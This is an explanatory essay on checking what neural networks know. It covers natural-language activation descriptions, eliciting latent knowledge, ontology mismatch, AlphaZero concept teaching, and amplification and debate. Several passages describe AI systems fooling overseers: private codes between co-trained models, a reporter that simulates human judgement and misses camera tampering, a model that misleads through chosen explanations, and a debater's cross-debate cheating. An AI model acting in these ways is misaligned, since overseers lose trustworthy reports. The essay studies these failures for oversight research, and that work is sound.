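A toy code shows how descriptions can be false and still allow perfect reconstruction. Suppose a network has only four activations, one for each of four breeds.

| Activation | True description | Description in code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A husky | A beagle |
| (0, 1) | A beagle | A poodle |
| (−1, 0) | A poodle | A malamute |
| (0, −1) | A malamute | A husky |

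A reconstructor trained on the code recovers every activation exactly, so the FVE is 1, as it is for the true descriptions. All 24 ways of matching four names to four activations allow perfect reconstruction, but only one is true.

Šekrst and Geld conclude that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation accurately. In their example, a description lists words that go with the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list. If so, replacing the remark about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would hardly change the score. Only an experiment on the model could show which claim was right.

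Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that a claim's truth affects how well the reconstructor works. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the results were noisy. Deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this pattern if the score depended on how close a claim's wording comes to the activation, because true claims are usually the closest. The test also covered only claims about the input text, so it provides no evidence about claims like the one about bad news.

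Whether real NLAs use codes depends partly on what counts as a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. However, the toy code could pass the same test, because a code made of false statements can survive any change that preserves their meaning. If "a beagle" stands for a husky, a French phrase for a beagle can stand for a husky too, as long as the reconstructor can read French.

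Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for codes of this kind by training small NLAs on invented stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct description of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, reconstruction came to depend on some false claims. Changing these false claims damaged reconstruction 53 to 89 per cent of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8 to 23 per cent of the time with one that had not trained alongside the verbaliser. True claims kept their effect with the new reconstructor. The false claims therefore served as a code between the two models that had trained together.

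Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen seemed to have a different problem. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2 per cent of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, since a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. But reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mostly on the general topic. This fits the hypothesis that a few true words are enough for reconstruction.

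Imitative generalisation would rule out the toy code. Its readers are people who use words in their ordinary senses, so a guidebook that swapped the breeds would lead them to wrong answers on D, where the correct answers are known. But it would not rule out the snow detector labelled "husky". Snow and huskies always appear together in D, so the label works there even when people read it in its ordinary sense.

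### Tests that need no activations

A model can also appear to read activations while getting its answers from somewhere else. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) re-examined a test used for LatentQA that asks for facts connected with the input, such as a country's currency. They compared LatentQA with an ordinary model that saw the input text and the question but no activations. With Llama, both scored 64 per cent. With Ministral, LatentQA scored 61 per cent and the ordinary model 68.

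Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own tests. They expect that a language model given the whole input would do well on all of them, so they use the scores to compare NLAs with one another, not to show that NLAs reveal something a reader couldn't learn from the input.

To find out where LatentQA's answers came from, Li and colleagues taught target models about invented people. When a person's name suggested their nationality, LatentQA named the right country 72 per cent of the time. This fell to 3 per cent when they shuffled the countries, and to zero when the names and attributes were fantasy words. LatentQA had apparently been relying on the names. Li and colleagues then taught the reader model, but not the target, about the fantasy people. LatentQA still gave correct answers, supposedly read from the target, between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending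 on the question. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since there were few possible answers, but the rest must have come from the reader's own knowledge.

This failure is not universal, since Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles answered some questions about invented people correctly. An NLA also starts with the same knowledge as the target. That may do no harm for z, because a true fact about proteins is equally useful whether it comes from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights. The source matters more to an overseer who wants to know why a model chose a particular plan, because a model can know a fact without using it.

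### Training the network so that others can check it

Dingeto's solution, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the reader. During training, small added predictors have to work out chosen facts from the activations at one layer, such as whether a certain word appeared recently in the text. The target model learns to keep these facts easy to read, because training minimises

error in predicting text + w × error of the added predictors,

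where w sets how much the second term matters. Afterwards, Dingeto discards the predictors and fits new ones, called probes, to check that the facts really are readable. This precaution proved necessary. In one run with 512 rare words, the original predictors got a low error just by saying that every word was absent, and the new probes could read nothing.

In the invented scenes, new NLAs trained on the altered model described the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. With 64 chosen words in Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the increase in the model's text-prediction error was too small to distinguish from zero. About 45 per cent of the words that a new verbaliser named were in the text, compared with 6 per cent for an unaltered model.

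The probes did much better than the verbaliser. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen words, a probe ranked the true one higher about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP. Dingeto also tested an attacker who inserts false words into a description, choosing those that lower its reconstruction score least. The attacker avoided about 87 per cent of the usual loss in score. The probe on the altered model still ranked true claims above false ones 95 per cent of the time, while the probe on the unaltered model did no better than chance.

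This lets an overseer check a description without trusting the model that wrote it, but only for facts that somebody listed in advance. RECAP gave no advantage on words outside the list. In the story of the diamond vault, the fact about transistors would not be on the list, because only the AI system knows it. Lengthening the list to 512 words also made the model clearly worse at predicting text. And a probe shows only that an activation contains a fact, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

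### Rewarding more than the best guess

Lek and colleagues leave the target model unchanged and change how training scores a description. A standard reconstructor predicts a single activation. In the toy example, suppose the verbaliser correctly writes "a husky or a poodle". This rules out half of the breeds, but the activations for the remaining two point in opposite directions and average to zero. If the prediction must have length 1, as in an NLA, its expected squared error is 2, the same as with no description, so training doesn't reward the verbaliser for the information it gave.

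Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description along with a blurred copy of the activation:

blurred activation = a × activation + b × random noise, with a² + b² = 1.

The reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the blurred point lies halfway between the activations for a husky and a beagle, "a husky or a poodle" rules out the beagle, so the reconstructor can recover the husky. Training repeats this with different amounts of noise and rewards descriptions that reduce the total error. The reward approximates how probable the true activation is given the text, so it can reflect every activation that fits a description, not just their average. In the toy example, the reward for the vague but true description is about one bit.

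The table shows the share of claims in each NLA's descriptions that the input did not support.

| Target model | NLA released by Anthropic | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

On most tests, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as those from standard training, and they were better written. But most of the descriptions' claims were still unsupported, and a language model made all these judgements. Lek and colleagues say that differences in how they ran the two methods make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward. The reward also doesn't require a description to be true. The code that swaps the breeds would still get a perfect score, because it identifies each activation as precisely as the true names do.

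### A reader that cannot learn a code

Private codes develop because the writer and the reader train together. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a reader whose weights never change. Its method, AVPO, trains the writer to recover a short text from the activation of the text's last token. The reader, a separate language model, then answers questions using only the recovered text. The writer produces eight versions for each activation, and AVPO trains it to prefer those that preserve the main point, a particular detail, and the names and numbers in the original.

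On activations from Llama, the best version of AVPO beat the strongest earlier method by 17.1 percentage points on questions about the main point and 9.3 on questions about details. Zhao and colleagues did not include an NLA in this comparison.

A further test used one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, which were unlike the training texts. Three earlier methods invented a name for the patient in 87 to 99 per cent of cases, but AVPO did so in only 10 per cent. It mostly avoided false names by leaving the name out, and gave the correct one just 3 per cent of the time. Omitting a detail is safer than inventing one, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs that detail. AVPO identified the patient's sex correctly in 70 per cent of cases, no better than a model given no information.

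A fixed reader brings this method closer to imitative generalisation, but the writer can still learn to exploit the reader's habits. In the main comparison, the same language model answered the questions, graded the answers and supplied the training rewards. A larger problem is that AVPO needs the original text as an answer key. An overseer usually has that text already, and recovering it doesn't show what the network has added from its own knowledge. If a network has worked out why a protein folds, there is no original text to compare a description with.

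### Changing one thing and predicting the result

The most direct test of a description is to change something and see whether the network behaves as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld propose testing claims about what an activation does in this way. They would edit the claim, as Anthropic did when it changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and compare the reconstructions from before and after the edit. If the two are the same, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the claim. If they differ, an overseer can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the new claim predicts.

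Success is not conclusive, because the added difference carries the meaning of the edit into the model, and the model may respond as it would if the new claim were in its prompt. That would show that the model can act on the claim, but not that the original activation represented it.

An experiment of this kind would not expose the false label on the snow detector. If someone strengthens the part labelled "husky", the network becomes more likely to answer "husky", as that label predicts. The true label, "snow", predicts the same result, because this network identifies huskies by the snow. To tell the labels apart, someone has to change the picture, for example by putting the husky on grass or by removing the dog and leaving the snow, and see whether the part still responds. They don't need a known answer for the edited picture, because they are testing what the part detects. People can therefore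 test labels on examples that are nothing like those in D.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a similar approach to evaluate explanations of how language models behave. An investigator thinks of changes to a prompt that might affect some behaviour, makes them and measures how often the behaviour then occurs. For example, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range. The paper turns these results into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less. The false claims also describe edits that the investigator thought worth trying, so a method for explaining models can't pass just by favouring plausible claims.

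These tests check only the changes that someone thinks to make. People would think of moving the husky to grass because they can see the snow. A protein of 300 amino acids offers 5,700 ways to replace one of them and about 16 million ways to replace two. A computer could run the network on a large share of these, but to test a label, someone also has to say which changes should affect the part. Biologists may not be able to do this if the label refers to a concept they don't have.

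## Can people learn concepts that only the model has?

A true label doesn't help people who lack the concept it names. Suppose that chemists in 1760 had owned a network that predicted what would burn. One of its parts might have responded to oxygen, but nobody had that concept yet. Most chemists believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston, and when Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in the 1770s, he called it "dephlogisticated air". A label that described the part in terms of phlogiston would have supported many correct predictions but misled its readers about what the network had learnt.

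Christiano and colleagues call this kind of gap an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts that a person or a model uses to describe the world. They think a mismatch could make imitative generalisation fail even if the search for z worked perfectly, because the z that predicts best may use concepts that people don't have.

### Two descriptions of the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. In the diamond vault example, the predictor is the part of the AI system that predicts the camera footage, and the reporter is the part that answers questions.

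Christiano and colleagues make the problem precise by supposing that the predictor and the owners both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with rules for how probable each value of a variable is, given the variables that point to it. The owners' net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

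The direct translator goes through all those points, finds the diamond and sets the owners' variable to match. The human simulator takes only the plan and the predicted footage from the predictor's net and judges them as a person would. It therefore misses a theft hidden by a rigged camera. The predictor must still represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted the footage.

Christiano's team limits the problem to questions with clear answers. For example, they count swapping the diamond for a fake as theft, but set aside borderline cases such as replacing its atoms one by one over many years. They have no formal definition of what a model knows, but they think they can do without one for now because every method they have considered fails even in cases where the model clearly knew better.

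### Where imitative generalisation fits in

Their research method is a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a possible case where it goes wrong. The builder's early proposals all try to give the reporter better training labels:

1. One person operates the vault and tries to fool another. The operator knows the plan, so the operator's labels are right even where an observer's would be wrong. The breaker replies that a reporter could reason as well as possible with people's existing concepts. It would get all these cases right and still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.
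2. AI assistants first teach people more science. The breaker's reply is that gradient descent may learn some things far more efficiently than science does.
3. People adopt whichever change to their own net lets them predict best. This is imitative generalisation.

The builder hopes that this search would add what people were missing, such as a better account of transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were, but a net could score well on prediction without doing so. The best net might have no variable for diamonds. It might also keep the name and change the meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted such a net could predict the footage better than before and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe. Enough data could outweigh a human prior against such a strange net, as with the white-pixel rule for huskies.

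Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. Without the code, people might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the underlying rules. With it, they might find the parts that correspond to people and tables within a few years, and the match might be obvious once they saw it. But the team wants to specify how people would recognise the right match for any neural net, and has no method for doing so.

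Imitative generalisation is still part of their wider plan. It would find the most useful knowledge, however opaque, and a solution to ELK would connect that knowledge to things people care about. Christiano came to ontology mismatch after considering imitative generalisation as a way to learn what a dangerous agent knows without training the agent. Under this plan, people would need a reliable translation only for ordinary concepts, such as whether somebody is alive, so other parts of z could be unreadable.

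### Attempts to favour the translator

Since the translator and the simulator do equally well on the training questions, Christiano and colleagues consider adding penalties that might favour the translator.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, while simulating people does not |
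| Computing time | The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done | Simulating people may be cheap on the questions used in training |
| Reliance on the predictor's last results | The simulator needs the finished footage, while the translator can stop earlier | It may be clear that people will see nothing wrong before it is clear whether a theft will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation fits one predictor, while a simulator works with any that produces footage | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
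| Inconsistent answers across cases | Honest answers fit together without extra work | A reporter may find a cheaper way to look consistent |

*ELK Proposal* describes a different approach, in which the predictor has to do part of its thinking inside an imitation of a human mind. The predictor hands over to the imitation at random moments, so it has an incentive to put its thoughts into human terms throughout. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger found a counterexample, in which the predictor sends the imitated person footage from extra, imaginary cameras instead of translating its thoughts. This would help the person think and lead to correct answers in training, but a clever enough theft could fool the imaginary cameras as well. *ELK Proposal* gives a 90 per cent chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

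In 2021 Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK has a solution that works in every case. Even if there is none, a real predictor might use concepts so close to human ones that they are easy to translate.

### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

The most detailed version of this hope is the alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful to almost any learner. A gas has too many molecules to track, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict nearly everything it does at a distance. Very different learners should therefore all form a concept like temperature.

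Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this idea exact with what they call natural latents. Suppose that each kennel in some region keeps a single breed, X₁ and X₂ are photographs of two dogs from the same kennel, and Λ is the breed. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Given Λ, neither photograph carries any further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
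- Either photograph alone is enough to determine Λ.

Suppose a network makes the same predictions about the photographs as people do, but uses a different natural latent, Λ′. Anyone can work out Λ′ from either photograph, so it must be something the photographs have in common. Once Λ is known, they have nothing further in common, so Λ must determine Λ′. The same argument with Λ and Λ′ swapped shows that Λ′ determines Λ. The two concepts are therefore the same except for how they are labelled, and an approximate version of this result holds when the conditions are nearly met.

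If "diamond" is a natural latent, a translation of it exists. But the proof assumes that people and the network make the same predictions, while ELK matters most when the network predicts better than people do. The result also depends on the data. If every husky kennel in D is covered in snow and no other kennel is, "snowy kennel" meets both conditions as well as "husky" does, and the theorem doesn't distinguish the two, even though they don't always occur together in D′. The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the translation.

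Christiano and colleagues can imagine clear-cut mismatches, such as a network that represents the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, or one that predicts society from abstract principles without modelling individuals. They worry more about messy mismatches. A network might mix habits of thought with beliefs about the world, or reason from correlations that don't separate into anything people would call concepts. They also find the optimistic view plausible, but think nobody knows enough to be confident in it.

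In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested for convergence by giving pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. They checked whether the items one network treated as most similar were also the most similar for the other. Better models agreed more, which Huh's team took as a sign that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. But agreement reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that is high. Convergence between these networks is also weak evidence of what an independent learner would do, since people wrote the captions and chose what to photograph.

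The chess program AlphaZero is a better test, because it learnt entirely from games against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from its network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which drive its better play. The deeper layers may hold concepts that people lack, or they may hold familiar ones in a form that the test could not detect.

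### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction, v, in the network's activations, and found concepts in four steps.

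1. **Choosing positions.** They compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, one slightly stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. These positions probably involve things that AlphaZero learnt late.
2. **Finding candidates.** For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several worse lines that its search had considered. They then looked for a direction with mostly zero entries for which v · h⁺ was higher than v · h⁻ at every step, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations along the chosen and the worse lines. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
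3. **Testing whether a concept can be taught.** They collected other positions that fitted the same direction and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the final version's move in less than a fifth of such positions. They then tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
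4. **Testing for novelty.** They tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in grandmasters' games, and again from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave a smaller error. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

About 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both tests. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023), one of the researchers, says that Lisa Schut, a former professional chess player, then went through the remaining concepts by hand.

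Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

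| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error (how much the average might vary by chance) of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight rises, two falls and an average of 0.85 imply enough spread between concepts for a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of some improvement.

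The study is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learnt these particular concepts. It included a comparison with random positions for the machine student but no comparison for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

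One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. The sacrifice leaves White better, but it would lose if Black's pawn were not on h6. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

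As best the researchers can describe it, the concept involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by placing one's own pieces better, but they concede that it is unclear exactly what its examples have in common. The players seem to have learned part of a skill that nobody has put into words, much as people learn dog breeds from photographs. People could use such a concept to answer questions in D′, but nobody could check in advance whether it was sound. This matters less in chess, because AlphaZero's results are a reason to trust its moves.

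### A model that teaches

In the talk, Kim argues that interpretability has gone wrong by trying to fit everything a model knows into concepts that people already have. The alternative is to expand the set of concepts people have. Kim's example is the Korean word *jeong*, which means an attachment between liking and love that is never romantic and grows only with time. An outsider would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it fully. Kim expects the gap between people and machines to be greater, since they don't even share experiences such as having a family.

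*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, a model holds a long conversation with a person, keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and chooses explanations to suit. The grandmasters had only AlphaZero's moves to study. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might notice that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slow manoeuvres, set suitable puzzles, and answer questions about moves it had rejected.

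To discuss the new concepts, people and models would need names for them. In a method called neologism learning, researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary for a concept that no existing word quite fits, such as "machine good" for what the model treats as a good answer. People can then ask the model about the word or use it in instructions. For chess, Kim and colleagues imagine a word like "super_chess_37". Unlike "dephlogisticated air", such a name doesn't make the concept seem familiar when it isn't, but people still have to learn what it means from examples and explanations, and they may misunderstand it. After Kim's talk, a listener pointed out that researchers keep misusing p-values, a standard tool of statistics, and asked how people would avoid reducing new concepts to something simpler, but Kim had no answer.

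A more serious weakness is that the model chooses what to teach. Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may leave out important behaviour, and that a deceptive model could use it to mislead people. They think inspecting the network directly may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest combining the two, with researchers altering parts of a network while the model explains what is happening, so that a false explanation would have to account for evidence that contradicts it. Even an honest model has to leave things out, and if it is judged by how well people feel they understand, it may favour lessons that are easy to follow. Treating the lessons as z and scoring them on D would be a better test, although it would miss an omission that mattered only in D′.

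Another listener asked Kim what would happen if people had still not learnt some important safety concepts. Kim replied that people's and machines' concepts will never fully match, that some may be beyond current human intelligence, and that researchers will have to choose which ones to study. This choice is hard for an overseer because a concept's value may be clear only to someone who already has it.

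### Checking the Jacobian counterexample and understanding it

A mathematical result from July 2026 shows how much checking can differ from understanding, even without an ontology mismatch. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two points that are close enough together to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart.

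Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found with the AI system Claude Fable. It is a map of three-dimensional space:

F(p, q, r) = ( (1+pq)³r + q²(1+pq)(4+3pq), q + 3p(1+pq)²r + 3pq²(4+3pq), 2p − 3p²q − p³r )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this with school algebra, though the calculation is long. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof software Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and other people published computer checks on the day of the announcement.

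None of this explains why such a map exists. In general, the determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total. The mathematician Terence Tao makes this point with somewhat different counts in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, and says that the formula looks like "a massive miracle". Others had already explained it geometrically. Tao set out to rewrite their explanation with less specialised algebra and as few unexplained coincidences as possible. His version, in slightly simplified notation, is as follows.

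1. The aim is to find a map that never merges nearby points but does merge some distant ones. Its starting space must also be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise, so that polynomial formulas convert one into the other and back.
2. Take a linear polynomial, L = at + b, and a quadratic one, Q = ct² + dt + e, and multiply them to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three different pairs, because any of its factors can be L. Multiplication therefore merges distant pairs.
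3. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. To remove this freedom, require that a²e − abd + b²c = 1. This quantity, the resultant, is zero if L and Q share a root, so the condition keeps L's root away from Q's. After a small change to the pair, the product still shows which root belongs to L, and nearby pairs never merge.
4. The remaining pairs form a four-dimensional space of the wrong shape. Keep only those whose product has a t² coefficient of 1, which means that ad + bc = 1. This leaves three dimensions.
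5. If a is not zero, then a, b and c determine d and e, so the pairs with any given value of a form a plane. If a is zero, the two conditions become b²c = 1 and bc = 1. They force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free, which gives a plane again. Tao then found polynomial coordinates that join all these planes into ordinary three-dimensional space.

Multiplication written in those coordinates becomes the original formula, apart from trivial changes of variable. This removes most of the apparent coincidences and shows that three points share one destination because a cubic has three roots. The remaining coincidence is that Step 4 works for only one of three types of slice. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why that type works.

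The formula alone shows that the conjecture is false in three dimensions, but it gives little help with a new question, such as whether the conjecture also fails in two. The post describes that question as still open. The digestion at least shows which features of the example a similar attempt would have to reproduce. An overseer answering questions in D′ also needs reasons as well as correct results.

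The digestion explains the map but not how Claude Fable found it, and z would not need to explain that either. Tao also had two advantages that a biologist studying a protein network would lack. The map was an exact three-line formula, and he could explain nearly all of it with roots, factors and resultants, which mathematicians have long known.

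## Can AI helpers read what is too long for the overseer?

One person would need decades to read the z for a fairly small language model, even if it held only the model's facts. Under Christiano's original proposal, nobody would have to read all of z, because AI helpers would find the parts that matter for a question and explain them to the overseer. The proposal relies on amplification and debate, two ways of organising the helpers that researchers had already devised for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for an unaided person.

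In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of an AI assistant and combines the answers. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly. Copies of that model then serve as the assistants in the next round, so the person can answer harder questions.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, a person decides which has the better case, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best strategy.

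### One question about a library

Suppose z is a library on economics, geology and engineering, and one question in D′ is whether lithium will cost more in ten years than it does now. The overseer has to take everything in the library as true and give a probability. With amplification, the work might go like this:

1. The overseer asks the assistants how fast demand for batteries will grow, how quickly mines can raise their output, and whether other materials could replace lithium.
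2. The copy that receives the question about mines splits it again, into how long a new mine takes to open and how far existing mines can expand.
3. Further copies take these questions, find the right pages and report what they have read.
4. Each copy combines the answers it receives and passes the result up. The overseer sees three short answers and settles on a probability.

In a debate, one model might give a probability of 70 per cent and the other 40 per cent. The first quotes a passage stating that new mines take ten years to open. The second quotes a passage stating that most extra lithium comes from expanding existing mines, which takes only three years. The first replies that the expanding mines are all in deserts and are running out of water. The dispute is now about the water supply of a few mines, and the judge can settle it by reading one more page.

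Splitting up questions cannot replace z. In another interview with Filan, Christiano pointed out that "What is the height of the Eiffel Tower?" doesn't break down into simpler questions that a person could answer by thinking. Somebody has to look up the height or measure it. Gradient descent puts many such facts into a network, and z is supposed to pass them on to people. Christiano compared z to a reference manual that people consult while they split up a task.

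### A library that nobody writes out

Christiano thought z might be trillions of words long. A model could produce any requested part of it, so nobody would have to write out or store the whole text. In the simplest version, the model receives a number, i, and returns the i-th word. Christiano doubted that this would work and preferred to arrange z as a tree. The top of the tree is a complicated object, which the model can unfold into several slightly simpler ones. The model can unfold each of those in turn, until the pieces are simple enough for a person to read, and it only has to unfold one piece at a time.

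With ten branches at each of nine levels, the tree has a billion leaves. If each leaf is a page that takes a minute to read, reading them all would take about 1,900 years without a break. But each leaf is only nine steps from the top, so a reader could reach it by comparing just 90 short summaries. The reader would depend on those summaries, though, and would have no reason to choose a branch if its summary left out the one fact that mattered.

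The search for z also becomes more manageable. As in Christiano's plan for searching over texts, a program adjusts a latent code, but here the code generates the whole tree. A small change to the code can alter millions of pages at once. The models that judge and use z also take the code as input, because giving them the entire tree-writing model would take too much computation. The result is a list of numbers that nobody can read, along with a model that turns it into readable pieces on request.

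Because the helpers are networks too, Christiano proposes training them on questions from both D and D′ to avoid bringing back the problem of distribution shift. This is possible because their rewards depend on human judgements rather than known answers. A false claim on a page of z that no question in D touches would not affect the fit to the data. Christiano expects the helpers that assess z's plausibility to look at such pages, because they could win the argument by showing that z is needlessly complicated.

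Christiano later came to expect z to be no larger than the network, but even a z that size would be too long for a person to read without help.

### Judging the whole from its parts

Reading selected parts of z is enough to use it but not to judge it, because the human prior applies to z as a whole. People can think about only a few statements at once, so they would have to combine judgements about small parts into a score for the whole, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains.

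In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Irving gives an example of why this is difficult. Suppose z contains several slightly different wordings of the claim that huskies are big, fluffy dogs like wolves, and people give each wording a probability of 0.9. The wordings are true or false together, so the probability that all of them are true is still about 0.9. If z also contains the claim that ripe tomatoes are usually red, again with a probability of 0.9, the probability that everything in z is true falls to about 0.8, because the tomato claim is independent of the husky claim. Treating a thousand wordings of the husky claim as independent would give a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵.

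It is hard to solve this problem by sorting related statements into groups and treating the groups as independent, because there is no natural place to divide them. A language model can get from huskies to tomatoes through a long series of sentences, each almost the same as the last, which is why the title calls the prior "smooth".

Irving hoped people might still be able to calculate the probability of z from the probabilities of all sets of n statements, for some small n. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this cannot be exactly right. In the table, each row has three statements about one roll.

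| Statements about the roll | Each alone | Any two together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 1 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The statements in the second row cannot all be true, but checking them two at a time would not reveal this. Passages from three distant parts of a library could conflict in the same way. However many passages are checked at a time, a larger set can contain a contradiction that those checks miss.

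The researcher Rohin Shah suggested using debate to handle the problem. One model might assign z a probability of 10⁻³⁰, made up of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. Its opponent assigns 10⁻²⁴, because it gives the second half 10⁻¹¹. They split the disputed half again, and after about 30 rounds they have narrowed the dispute from a billion sentences to one. The judge then has to decide how probable that sentence is, given everything else in z. Shah thought the models could debate this like any other question, quoting from z as needed. Irving replied that neither he nor Shah knew what such a debate would look like, and took this as some evidence that a workable one might not exist.

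Irving also described a way to cheat that no single debate would reveal. Suppose there are 100 rival accounts of how a disease spreads, of which at most one can be true. A model could defend a probability of 5 per cent for whichever account was under discussion. Each figure seems modest, but together they add up to 500 per cent, when the total should be at most 100. To catch this, people need to sample many debates and compare them. Evan Hubinger proposed letting a debater question a copy of its opponent that has not yet seen the current question. The debater could then show the judge what the opponent would have said in other debates.

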